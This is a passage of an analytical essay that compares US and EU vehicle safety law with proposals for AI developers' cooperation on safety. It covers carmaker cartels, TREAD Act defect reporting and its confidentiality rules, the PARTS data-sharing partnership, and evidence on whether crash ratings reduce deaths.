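The European Commission made firmer findings in July 2021, against Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche. Their diesel cars injected AdBlue, a urea solution, into the exhaust to break down harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. Each could then be confident that the others would not clean much beyond the legal minimum, although the technology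 allowed it. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel purely for holding back technical development.

The third case comes closest to a non-competition norm. In April 2025 the Commission fined 15 carmakers and the European carmakers' association about €458 million for a cartel on recycling old vehicles that had run from 2002 to 2017. Mercedes-Benz, which had exposed the cartel, was not fined. The companies had agreed not to pay dismantlers for processing scrapped cars, and not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled or how much recycled material went into a new one. The Commission concluded that they wanted to stop buyers from considering recycling when choosing a car, which would reduce the pressure to do more than the law required. Renault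 received a smaller fine partly because it had asked to be left out of the agreement not to advertise recycled material.

If AI developers agreed never to advertise safety, they would be doing much the same thing with a different product quality. They might sincerely want to make failures easier to share, but the agreement would also spare each of them from having to match a safer rival. An outsider would find it hard to tell which motive mattered more.

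Defenders of cooperation reply that companies can share technical data about failures without agreeing on what to build, how fast to build it or what to say in advertisements. The 2021 case supports them, because the Commission told the carmakers that parts of their AdBlue cooperation raised no concerns, including a standard filler neck for the tank and jointly developed dosing software. American carmakers also pool some safety data.

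The two-firm example shows a difficulty with this reply, because sharing benefited a firm only if its rival could not exploit the reports in advertising. Companies that share data but remain free to advertise anything may therefore share very little. A narrower promise might be enough. Members could agree not to use one another's confidential reports in marketing but remain free to advertise their own records and any independent test results. They would still compete on safety, and the restriction would cover only information they would not have seen without the exchange. That should be much easier to defend than a pledge of general silence about safety, though a competition authority would still look at the details.

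### What antitrust officials said in 2026

Besides data sharing, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver in his September essay, so that the leading laboratories could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new rules. He compared the combination to "moat-digging", meaning that it could protect the leading companies from newcomers.

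Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming but reached a similar conclusion. He suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet with any laboratory that had a specific concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered information such as malware signatures, not prices, output or business plans. The department is reportedly considering new guidance for AI.

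The legal briefing on Mondaq applies the same distinction to AI. Incident reports, vulnerabilities and defensive techniques resemble the material the 2014 statement covers. Release dates, spending on training and the pace of development are much closer to the decisions that competitors are supposed to make separately. On that reading, most of what SAFE proposes looks fairly safe legally, but an agreement among laboratories to slow down does not.

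Official reassurance has limits, because private parties can also bring antitrust cases. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google have already been sued for allegedly agreeing to lower the quality of their products and improve them more slowly. The newsletter also reports that six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, promising to meet regularly to set safety standards. It suggests that this promise could work in practice as the waiver Amodei wanted. But the accord is voluntary, and only Congress can add a new exemption to antitrust law, so the companies may still have to justify those meetings to a judge.

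## The case for compulsory reporting: US vehicle defect and recall law

In the five-firm and two-firm examples, every firm chose whether to disclose. American carmakers have much less choice about safety defects, and supporters of compulsory reporting think the law accounts for most of the industry's openness. In their view, the Alder's maker tells NHTSA about the wiring because the law requires it to. The maker would have the same duty if crash-test ratings did not exist, so competition over ratings neither causes the report nor prevents it.

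A recall costs a carmaker money straight away, while the harm from waiting falls mostly on other people at some uncertain date. Even a conscientious manager can find reasons to wait for another month of data, so the case for compulsory reporting doesn't depend on carmakers being unusually dishonest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to AI. It favours systems for reporting adverse events because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious failure.

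### Firestone and the TREAD Act

The duty to recall is older than the duty to send regular data. According to NHTSA's *Confidential Business Information* (2007), a rule on which manufacturers' data the agency keeps secret, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966 and in 1974 added the defect provisions that underlie the present recall duty.

Before 2000, a manufacturer had to tell NHTSA very little until it decided that its product had a safety defect. It sent the agency copies of its technical service bulletins, which advise dealers on repairs, and similar communications. NHTSA also received complaints directly from owners. But a company could be paying hundreds of injury claims about one part without NHTSA knowing.

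The Firestone tyre failures exposed this gap. The tread on some Firestone tyres supplied for the Ford Explorer, a popular sport utility vehicle, peeled away at speed, and many of the affected Explorers rolled over. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2000, and Firestone announced a recall of 14.4 million tyres on 9 August. The agency eventually linked the failures to 271 deaths in the United States. Ford had begun replacing the tyres on Explorers in the Gulf states a year before the American recall, and no American law required it to tell NHTSA.

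NHTSA gives only a partial explanation when it says that the reporting rules of the time had not given it enough information to identify the defect. In July 1998 a researcher at State Farm, a large insurer, told the agency about 21 cases of tread failure, but NHTSA did not open its investigation for almost two years. More data would have helped only if somebody at the agency had noticed the pattern and acted on it.

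Congress responded with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation Act, or TREAD Act, which became law on 1 November 2000, less than three months after the recall. It required NHTSA to write rules for *early warning reports*, in which manufacturers must regularly submit data on deaths, injuries, claims and complaints. Manufacturers must also report safety recalls they conduct abroad, so Ford would now have to report its replacement programme in the Gulf.

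NHTSA had been publishing crash-test results for two decades by then, and supporters of compulsory reporting can point out that competition over those results had not revealed the tyre failures. Supporters of open competition can fairly reply that nobody was rating tyres for tread separation or vehicles for rollover. Congress seems to have seen merit in both arguments, because the TREAD Act also ordered NHTSA to develop a rollover test and publish the results for car buyers.

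### From the first fire to the free repair

Suppose the first Alder burns on 5 January. Its owner sends the manufacturer a written claim for the car and a scorched garage door. That month, dealers replace several dozen corroded connectors under warranty, and a company engineer inspects one and writes a report.

All of this goes into the manufacturer's next early warning report, which is governed by Part 579 of the federal transport regulations. For each model, model year and component, the company counts property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports, in which its staff, dealers and large fleet customers describe problems. Makers of cars and other light vehicles all use the same list of 18 systems and components, so the Alder's fires and corroded connectors would add to its electrical figures. The company also sends copies of some field reports, but not those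 from dealers.

For deaths and injuries, the manufacturer must describe each incident instead of just counting it. It has to report an incident if somebody makes a claim against it or sends it a notice alleging that a defect was to blame, even if it doesn't agree that the product was at fault. It must also report claims over deaths abroad if the vehicle is the same as or very similar to one sold in the United States.

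The reports are quarterly. In 2004 NHTSA extended the deadline from 30 to 60 days after the quarter ends, with copies of field reports due 15 days later. The manufacturer could therefore wait until 30 May to report the fire of 5 January, nearly five months after it happened. This is early compared with a recall, but too late to warn anyone during the first winter.

Smaller manufacturers have lighter reporting duties. The original rule required full quarterly reports from anyone making 500 or more vehicles of a given type each year. NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting Regulations* (2009) raised the threshold to 5,000 for most types of vehicle. Manufacturers below it must still report claims involving deaths.

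NHTSA then has to find the Alder among everything else it receives. From 2004 to 2006, about 60 light-vehicle manufacturers reported nearly 163 million warranty claims, almost 9.5 million consumer complaints and more than 5.8 million field reports. Most warranty claims are unrelated to safety, so analysts look for a component in one model that fails unusually often. A 2015 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA was not following standard statistical practice in this work and did little to check whether manufacturers' reports were complete.

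If the Alder does stand out, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation can open a preliminary evaluation and send the manufacturer detailed questions, which it must answer. If investigators are still concerned after reading the answers, they begin an engineering analysis, which may include tests of the part. The manufacturer can end the process at any point by announcing a recall, and usually does so if the evidence is against it. If it refuses, the agency can order a recall after a public hearing, and the manufacturer can challenge the order in court.

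Suppose the Alder's maker gives in by the autumn and decides that the wiring is a safety defect. Part 573 of the regulations then gives it five working days to notify NHTSA. The company must report how many cars are affected, describe the defect and give a dated history of the events that led to its decision, including a summary of the warranty claims and field reports. NHTSA publishes these notices, so anybody can read at least the company's own account of what it knew and when.

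The five-day deadline is weak because it runs from the manufacturer's own decision. A company that keeps commissioning studies of the connector can say that it has not decided yet. In a 1980s case against General Motors, a federal court held that the duty also applies once a manufacturer should have known about the defect. NHTSA can therefore penalize deliberate delay, but it has to prove what the company's managers understood at a given date, and most of the evidence is in the company's files.

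Part 577 covers the letters to owners. The manufacturer must mail them within 60 days of notifying NHTSA and explain the risk in plain terms. If it doesn't have enough new connectors by then, it sends a warning first and a second letter when the parts arrive. It must repair the car, replace it or refund the price, and it can't charge for this if the car is up to 15 years old. Owners don't have to respond, and many recalled cars are never repaired.

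### What the public can see

In the months before the recall notice, NHTSA has a good deal of information that Alder owners do not. The table shows which types of early warning data the 2007 rule made confidential.

| Type of data | What NHTSA receives | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | A description of each incident | Yes, except the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number |
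| Property damage claims | Counts | Yes |
| Consumer complaints to the manufacturer | Counts | No |
| Warranty claims | Counts | No |
| Field reports | Counts, and copies of some | No |
| Production figures | Numbers made | Yes for light vehicles, no for most others |

A manufacturer can ask NHTSA to keep a report secret even if it falls into one of the public categories. Production figures matter because ten fires in a model that sold 20,000 vehicles indicate a much higher fire rate than ten in a model that sold two million.

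If an Alder owner complains to NHTSA, anyone can read the complaint on the agency's website, but a complaint to the manufacturer only adds one to a confidential count. This distinction confused many of the private individuals who commented on the proposed rule. They thought NHTSA was about to hide complaints and investigation records that it already published, and the agency had to explain that it would keep publishing them.

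The legal basis for the secrecy is Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. The exemption protects confidential commercial information. In 2007, information that a company had been forced to submit counted as confidential if releasing it would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm, or would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Early Warning Reporting Class Determinations* gives both reasons for withholding warranty claims, field reports and complaints.

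The argument about competitive harm is that publishing the counts would give rivals free research. Warranty figures for each component show which parts last and which fail. A rival could avoid the supplier of the Alder's connector without paying to test it, or could quote the figures in its advertising. The figures can also mislead, because a manufacturer with a generous warranty will pay more claims than one that rejects most of them.

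The second reason is that publicity could reduce the information in the reports, even though manufacturers are required to file them. NHTSA can only demand information that a company has collected. A manufacturer that expected newspapers to publish its warranty counts could approve fewer claims or put less effort into recording complaints, and its reports would still be accurate.

Public Citizen, a consumer group that had sued over an earlier version of the rule, rejected this reasoning in *Bush's Early Warning Rule Leaves Public in the Dark*, which calls the claim of commercial harm "implausible" and argues that secrecy will certainly harm the public. But under the court decisions that applied at the time, once NHTSA had found that competitive injury was likely, it could not release the data just because the public had a strong interest in them.

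NHTSA also had a practical reason for deciding by category. About 500 manufacturers were filing every quarter, and the agency expected nearly all of them to request secrecy each time, adding about 2,000 requests a year to the 450 or so it already handled. It would have had to withhold the data, including some about deaths and injuries, while each request was pending.

According to NHTSA's *Confidential Business Information* (2008), the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, petitioned the agency to rescind the confidential categories, but they were still in the regulations in January 2025. In 2019 the Supreme Court also made such information easier to withhold by ruling that the government no longer has to show substantial competitive harm if a company customarily keeps the information private and submitted it under an assurance of privacy.

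Tyre manufacturers wanted much more secrecy than NHTSA gave them. A clause in the TREAD Act bars the agency from disclosing early warning data "pursuant to section 30167(b)" of the Safety Act unless it decides that disclosure would help it carry out certain duties, such as recalls. The Rubber Manufacturers Association argued that this clause also blocked requests under the Freedom of Information Act. If the association were right, nearly all early warning data, including reports of deaths, would be secret by default.

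The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Rubber Manufacturers Ass'n* (July 2008). Judge Merrick Garland wrote that "the plain language of the TREAD Act means what it says". Section 30167(b) requires NHTSA to publish information about defects on its own initiative when that would help it enforce the law. Under the same section, this duty is in addition to those in the Freedom of Information Act, so a limit on disclosure under section 30167(b) does not restrict requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

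The court ruled only that the TREAD Act does not exempt all early warning data from public requests. It did not consider whether NHTSA was right to keep warranty claims and complaints confidential under Exemption 4, so those stayed secret. In *Court Upholds Public Access to Crash Data*, Public Citizen welcomed the decision as a victory for access to reports of deaths, injuries and property damage.

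In the Alder's case, the public could see the claim for the scorched garage and any injuries, but not the dozens of corroded connectors that dealers had replaced, which would probably have been the first sign of trouble. American law requires the manufacturer to report this information to NHTSA, but the public does not see it until the manufacturer files a recall notice or the agency decides to publish it.

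### Fines, prison and rewards

A manufacturer that fails to report or recall faces civil penalties. Before the TREAD Act, the maximum penalty for a related series of violations was under $1 million, and Congress has raised that limit several times since. After an inflation adjustment at the end of 2024, the limits were $27,874 for each violation and about $139 million for a related series. Each defective car can count as a separate violation, so a delayed recall can reach the overall limit at about 5,000 cars, and the maximum does not rise for larger recalls.

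Suppose there are 500,000 Alders on the road and each repair costs $300, so a recall costs $150 million. If the manufacturer hides the defect and NHTSA finds out, the manufacturer pays for the recall and the maximum fine, a total of $289 million. A manufacturer that considered only these two sums would expect to save money by hiding the defect if it thought the chance of being caught was below about 52 per cent. Lawsuits and lost sales can cost more than the fine, and most managers don't want to put their customers at risk of a house fire. Even so, a fine of this size is a weak deterrent when detection is unlikely.

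Prison is a stronger threat to individual managers. The TREAD Act made it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to lie in required reports to NHTSA or conceal facts from them with the specific intention of misleading the agency. The penalty applies only if the defect has killed or seriously injured someone. A safe harbour lets people avoid prosecution under this provision if they didn't know at the time that the violation would lead to a fatal or serious accident, and if they correct the report within a reasonable time, which NHTSA's regulations define as 30 days.

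The safe harbour gives somebody who has filed a misleading report a reason to come forward quickly, but it does not protect a manager who already knew that people could die. It is also much narrower than the protection Accascina received from NASA's aviation reporting system, because a manufacturer that corrects a report can still face a civil penalty and a recall.

In 2015 Congress authorised rewards for informers to make detection more likely. An employee or contractor of a manufacturer, parts supplier or dealership can receive between 10 and 30 per cent of what the government collects, if the total is more than $1 million. An informer would receive between $14 million and $42 million from the maximum fine on the Alder's maker. Employees usually have to report the problem internally first if the company has a system that protects them from retaliation. NHTSA made its first award, of more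 than $24 million, to a former Hyundai engineer in 2021. It did not finish writing the programme's rules until December 2024.

Rewards help most with information too specific to show up in quarterly counts. An engineer at the Alder's maker might know that a manager had told staff to describe the fires as "thermal events", or that a cheaper connector had failed its corrosion test. NHTSA might never think to ask about either.

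The reporting duties have changed little in recent years. In 2025 NHTSA was still describing the same categories of early warning data, and its guide for manufacturers, *Early Warning Reporting*, still sets a quarterly schedule. The agency's ability to use the data is more doubtful, because it lost roughly a quarter of its staff in 2025 after the federal government encouraged employees to leave. Fewer people are available to read the reports and follow up on suspicious ones.

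### Carmakers that pool their data

American carmakers also share some safety information voluntarily, though they took a long time to agree to it. At a meeting NHTSA called while Mark Rosekind was running it, between late 2014 and early 2017, airline safety staff explained to carmakers how they had learned to share information about close calls. Mark Millam, a vice president at the Flight Safety Foundation, attended and learned that the car industry was resisting such sharing, which he attributed to a lack of trust. This is one outsider's account, but carmakers had an obvious reason to be wary, since the agency inviting them to share could also fine them.

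In 2017 a group of carmakers began working with NHTSA and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to adapt aviation's data-sharing programme. This led to the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) a year later. PARTS's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025) lists 11 carmakers as members, including General Motors, Ford, Toyota, Honda and Hyundai.

The members send their data to MITRE, which combines and analyses them. Every member receives the combined results, and each carmaker also gets a private comparison of its own vehicles with the average. Carmakers do not see each other's figures, and NHTSA, which is also a member, receives only the combined results. MITRE promises members that their data are "never used for competitive advantage".

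According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, the Transportation Department pays the partnership's whole cost. NHTSA and each carmaker get one vote apiece, and the partnership acts only when they all agree. Carmakers can leave at any time.

PARTS has mostly studied driver assistance systems, such as automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision looks imminent. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) used equipment records for 98 million vehicles of 168 models. The records came from nine carmakers that together accounted for more than 80 per cent of US car and light-truck sales in 2023. MITRE matched them with police reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million vehicles that had been in crashes, 2.1 million of them in the types of crash the systems are meant to prevent.

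Police reports don't show how far each car had been driven, so researchers can't tell from crash counts alone whether cars with emergency braking crash less because of the system or because their owners drive less. PARTS used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which compares crashes the system is meant to prevent with crashes it should not affect. Suppose that cars without emergency braking run into the car ahead 100 times for every 100 crashes of the second kind, and cars with it do so 51 times. The estimated reduction is 49 per cent, however far either group drove. The researchers also adjusted for differences such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

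The study found that emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes by 49.1 per cent overall, and those causing at least a moderate injury by 55.3 per cent. The overall reduction rose from 44 per cent for older systems to 53 per cent for newer ones. Systems designed to brake for pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes that injured them by only 8.5 per cent. Lane-departure warnings alone had no significant effect, but when the car could also steer itself back into its lane, single-vehicle crashes off the road fell by about 5 per cent.

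These figures apply to cars built with a system, because PARTS had no data on whether drivers had switched it off. They are also averages across manufacturers, so a buyer can learn from the study that emergency braking is worth having, but not whose version works best.

PARTS supports the narrower promise suggested for AI developers. Its members compete fiercely for crash ratings, yet they pool data under an arrangement that gives them nothing to use against one another. But the information they have agreed to share carries fairly little risk for them. Carmakers are usually happy to help show that a feature they sell prevents crashes, and if one carmaker's figure is lower than a rival's, it stays private. They have not used PARTS to warn one another about defects, and a comparison of braking systems would not reveal corroded wiring in the Alder. Because every PARTS decision must be unanimous,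 a carmaker with something to hide could also block a study that might expose it, but it cannot block its early warning reports.

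## Do crash ratings measure safety and change what is built?

The crash ratings that PARTS members compete for are useful only if fewer people die in higher-rated cars, buyers prefer those cars, and carmakers change their designs to earn better ratings. Researchers have tested all three conditions, and the results are mostly encouraging, though much of the evidence comes from IIHS's studies of its own ratings.

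### How NHTSA works out a star

Suppose an early prototype of the Alder hits NHTSA's barrier. Sensors in the driver dummy record how violently its head slows down, the load on its neck, how far the seat belt and airbag push in its chest, and the force on its thighs. For each body part, NHTSA uses a curve to convert the reading into a probability of injury. Researchers built these curves largely from experiments on human cadavers. For the neck, they matched tests on pigs with tests on dummies.

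NHTSA then works out the chance that the driver suffers at least one of the injuries. It multiplies the chances of escaping each one and subtracts the result from 1:

P = 1 − (1 − head) × (1 − neck) × (1 − chest) × (1 − femur)

Suppose the prototype's readings give a risk of 1 per cent for the head, 5 per cent for the neck, 4 per cent for the chest and 1 per cent for the femur, or thighbone. The chance of escaping all four injuries is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.99, or about 0.894, so the combined risk is 10.6 per cent. Adding the four risks would give 11 per cent, because it would count a driver with two injuries twice. The formula assumes the injuries are independent, which is a simplification because a crash that puts more force on the chest will often put more force on the head too.

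The last step is to divide the combined risk by a baseline of 15 per cent, the average for drivers in the 2008 models that NHTSA had tested. The prototype scores 10.6 ÷ 15, or 0.71.

| Combined risk of injury | Risk divided by the 15% baseline | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Under 0.67 | 5 |
| 10% to under 15% | 0.67 to under 1.00 | 4 |
| 15% to under 20% | 1.00 to under 1.33 | 3 |
| 20% to under 40% | 1.33 to under 2.67 | 2 |
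| 40% or more | 2.67 or more | 1 |

That earns four stars. The engineers then adjust the seat belt to press less hard, and the chest risk falls from 4 to 3 per cent. The combined risk drops to 9.7 per cent and the score to 0.65, so the Alder goes on sale with five stars. On NHTSA's chest curve, the improvement corresponds to compressing the dummy's chest by about 26 millimetres instead of 29. Small differences near a cut-off matter enough that somebody asked the agency how it rounds its figures. In 2014 NHTSA published a correction explaining that it had been using ordinary rounding rather than the method named in its notice.

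The 9.7 per cent is not a forecast for a particular driver. The neck curve, for example, never falls below about 3.8 per cent, even if the dummy's neck registers no load. The chest curve depends on age, which NHTSA sets at 35. At 65, the same 26 millimetres would mean a chest risk of about 15 per cent, which alone would cut the Alder to two stars.

The calculation covers only the driver in a frontal crash. NHTSA's frontal rating averages the risks to the driver and the front passenger. The agency's overall rating gives frontal crashes a weight of five-twelfths, side crashes four-twelfths and rollovers three-twelfths, roughly matching how often each type injures people wearing seat belts.

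### Evidence from real crashes

A formula like this could be precise but have little to do with real crashes, so researchers have compared ratings with deaths. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, studied the small overlap test, the IIHS crash that involves only a quarter of the car's width. For each grade, they divided the number of drivers killed in frontal crashes by the number involved in police-recorded frontal crashes. They adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash.

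Drivers of vehicles rated good were 12 per cent less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The reduction was 11 per cent for vehicles rated acceptable and a statistically insignificant 5 per cent for those rated marginal. The grades therefore separate the top half of the scale from the bottom, but the study gives a buyer little reason to choose good over acceptable.

The 12 per cent figure may well understate the benefit in the type of crash the test simulates. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains that federal crash records do not identify small overlap crashes, so the sample included every kind of frontal crash from 2012 to 2020. Earlier IIHS research found that small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good ratings in the older test. If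 the stronger structures helped only in those crashes, they would have to cut deaths there by nearly half to produce a 12 per cent fall overall.

The bias could also run in the other direction, because a carmaker that redesigns the front of a model for a new test will often improve its airbags and seat belts at the same time. The adjustments that Teoh and Monfort list would not separate the effects of these changes. Drivers would still be safer, but the small overlap structure would account for only part of the improvement.

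Evidence on the older IIHS test, in which 40 per cent of the car's width hits the barrier, is more mixed. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) found that in head-on crashes between two rated vehicles, the driver of a vehicle rated good had about 74 per cent lower odds of death than the driver of one rated poor. The confidence limits ran from 28 to 91 per cent, so the true reduction could be much smaller. In a broader set of collisions between similar vehicles, the estimated reduction was 34 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

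In *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, the Swedish researchers Lie and Tingvall (2002) studied collisions between two cars. To account for differences in crash severity, they compared each driver's injuries with those of the other driver, who had been through the same crash. In collisions involving three-star cars, 127 drivers of those cars suffered severe or fatal injuries, compared with 208 drivers of the cars they collided with, a ratio of 0.61. For two-star cars, the numbers were 135 and 146, a ratio of 0.92.

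Lie and Tingvall found that cars with three or four stars were about 30 per cent safer than cars with two stars or no rating. Part of this gap came from weight. The three-star cars were on average 190 kilograms heavier than the two-star cars, and in a collision the heavier car changes speed less. After Lie and Tingvall removed the effect of weight, three-star cars were 16 per cent safer than two-star cars, and four-star cars were 21 per cent safer. Their data on severe injuries in the four-star group came from only 59 collisions, and they found no clear benefit for minor injuries.

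They also warned that the result doesn't prove the ratings are predictive, particularly for a single model. A company that takes safety seriously may build cars that do well both in the laboratory and on the road, but a car designed purely to pass the tests might not protect people as well. A study of past ratings can't rule out that possibility for a new car.

*Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP* (Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, 2019) used a much larger Swedish sample of about 200,000 two-car crashes. The risk of a fatal injury was 40 per cent lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, plus or minus 16 percentage points, and the risk of permanent impairment was 42 per cent lower. Five-star cars tend to be newer, however, and Euro NCAP has changed its tests repeatedly, so stars from different years are not quite equivalent. The study also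 found steady improvement in cars launched since the early 1980s. Some of that improvement came before Euro NCAP existed, so its ratings can't explain all of it.

Together, these studies are good evidence that ratings reflect how well a group of cars protects the people inside, and are not just marketing. The benefit varies a great deal with the test and the method, and a buyer cannot use any of the studies to work out how much safer one particular model is than another.

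### Do buyers respond?

On 14 August 2012, IIHS announced the first results of its small overlap test. The Volvo S60 was one of two cars in its class rated good. Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test*, reported on interviews with managers at 206 of the 314 Volvo dealerships in the United States. Dealers who gave sales figures sold 41 per cent more S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before.

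IIHS repeated the exercise the next year, after testing small sport utility vehicles. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* (Cicchino, 2013) compared the Subaru Forester, which did well, with the Jeep Patriot, which received the lowest grade. Among dealers who gave figures, Forester sales rose by 14 per cent from one week to the next, while Patriot sales fell by 2 per cent. In IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013), the institute's president, Adrian Lund, said "Safety sells," the reverse of an old Detroit saying.

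The surveys are weak evidence for such a confident claim. They compare a single week with the week before, and the figures come from dealers willing to share them with the organisation that had rated the cars. A sales promotion or advertising campaign could have caused some of the increase. Sales across all Subaru models rose by 11 per cent in the same week, nearly as much as Forester sales. IIHS suggests that a good result for one model benefits the whole brand, which is plausible, but Subaru's sales might have risen that week anyway.

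The Patriot is a difficult case for supporters of open safety competition because it did about as badly as a car can do in the test and sold almost as well as before. In the five-firm example, firms disclose because buyers pay less for the worst products. If buyers reward a good grade but hardly notice a bad one, publishing a bad result hurts a carmaker less, but the carmaker also has less reason to fix the car.

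Duong and Scott (2025) provide better evidence in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* They used registrations of new vehicles in Texas from 2014 to 2019 to study how receiving IIHS's Top Safety Pick award affected a model's sales. Award winners may also be better made or better looking, so higher sales may have nothing to do with safety. Duong and Scott addressed this problem by using changes in the award's rules. IIHS bases the award on the combined results of eight tests and revises the requirements from year to year. In 2018, for example, it began to require at least an acceptable result in a test that had not counted in 2017, so a model with a marginal result in that test could lose the award without becoming less safe.

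They compared models with the same test results but a different award status, and estimated that the award raises demand for a model by about 11 per cent. This would increase an average model's market share from 0.6 to just under 0.67 per cent. They found similar effects in a smaller sample of vehicles with NHTSA ratings. They found no significant effect on sales when they applied award rules from earlier years that were no longer in force.

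The 11 per cent gain includes the effect of promotion, since carmakers and dealers advertise the award. This doesn't weaken the case for competition, because the carmaker profits from the award either way. But the finding doesn't show that buyers understand the tests. Duong and Scott's method measures the value of the award while the car stays the same, and it assumes that shoppers notice the award but not the eight results behind it. An 11 per cent gain is a strong incentive to meet whatever requirements the tester sets, so the effect on safety depends heavily on whether those requirements are the right ones.

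### What carmakers changed

When IIHS introduced the small overlap test in 2012, about 10 per cent of the vehicles it tested were rated good and 40 per cent were rated poor. By 2023 virtually every vehicle it tested was rated good. American safety standards do not include a small overlap crash, so it is hard to explain this change without the rating.

NHTSA has similar figures for driver assistance systems, which it recommends with checkmarks on its website instead of stars. In 2011, when it began recommending forward collision warning, about 6 per cent of vehicles had a system that met its requirements. By 2023, 92 per cent did. For automatic braking before an imminent crash, the share rose from under 5 per cent in 2017 to more than 80 per cent of 2023 models, according to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025).

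The agency regards these increases as proof that checkmarks work, but other factors contributed. Sensors became cheaper, and in 2016 twenty carmakers promised NHTSA and IIHS that they would make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all their new cars by 2022. Buyers did not seem eager for the technology at first, since people in focus groups that NHTSA held before it introduced the checkmarks described crash avoidance features as "nice to haves" rather than "must haves". The ratings probably sped up a change that was coming anyway, whereas they seem to have started the change for small overlap crashes.

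### How ratings fail

When a rating scheme succeeds in making cars safer, most cars score well and the ratings become less useful to shoppers. Public Citizen complained that 88 per cent of the 2003 models NHTSA tested had four or five stars for the driver, which left shoppers with little to choose between. In 2008, NHTSA tried to spread the scores out again by setting the cut-offs so that only vehicles performing exceptionally well, roughly the best 15 per cent of those tested, would earn five stars. But it kept the 15 per cent baseline fixed so that buyers could compare cars from different years. As cars improved, they moved up the scale and bunched together again.

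The National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* calls five stars "a mere participation trophy", with nearly all manufacturers earning four or five. That may be good news for buyers, but the stars give manufacturers no reason to make a five-star car safer. An Alder with a combined risk of 5 per cent would get the same five stars in the frontal test as one with a risk of 9.7 per cent.

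Carmakers can also improve only what the test measures. The first small overlap test hit only the driver's side. In 2016 IIHS ran a passenger-side test on seven small sport utility vehicles that had good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side too. Some of the others had visibly stronger structures on the left than on the right. Their ratings were accurate for the driver's side, but a family might reasonably have assumed that they covered both front seats.

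The people who design ratings know about this danger. In 2008 General Motors wanted NHTSA to give more weight to the driver than to passengers, because most cars carry only a driver. Ford objected that this would undervalue passenger protection. NHTSA sided with Ford, partly because it feared that carmakers would otherwise leave their best safety equipment out of the other seats.

Outright cheating is a different problem. In April 2023 Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, admitted that it had modified the door trim on cars used in side-impact tests, so the tested cars differed from the ones it sold. An outside committee later found 174 irregularities in tests covering 64 models, including some that Daihatsu built for other brands. The oldest irregularity dated from 1989. In some cases staff had used a timer to set off the airbags, although the test required the car's own sensors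 to do it. Daihatsu stopped all shipments of its cars in December 2023. The committee put much of the blame on extremely tight development schedules.

These were tests that governments require before a car can be sold, and Daihatsu ran them itself. The scandal suggests that somebody other than the manufacturer should do the testing, but it isn't evidence that competition for stars leads to cheating. In 2008, NHTSA rejected a proposal to let carmakers run the star tests under its supervision. It pointed out that a company could crash several cars and report only the best result, and that the company would know which car was going to the laboratory, whereas the agency tests a random sample. NHTSA is less strict about driver assistance systems, which it gives a checkmark if the carmaker attests that they passed.

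A tester can deal with most of these failures by changing the test, and supporters of ratings say testers do this. IIHS began to rate the passenger's side in 2017, and by 2023 virtually every vehicle it tested earned a good rating on both sides. Its award rules have generally become stricter over time, and Euro NCAP has revised its scheme many times. Supporters see bunching at the top as a sign that carmakers have met one standard and that the tester should set a new one.

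That reply is convincing for IIHS, which answers to insurers and can change its rules when it likes, but less so for NHTSA. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program (NCAP)* (2008) announced that the agency's 2008 overhaul would start with model year 2011 instead of 2010. There was no comparable upgrade for more than a decade. A Federal Register notice (2015) shows that NHTSA was already considering tests of how well cars protect pedestrians in December 2015. In late 2024 it decided to add such tests, along with four driver assistance systems, from model year 2026. In September 2025 it postponed the changes to model year 2027.

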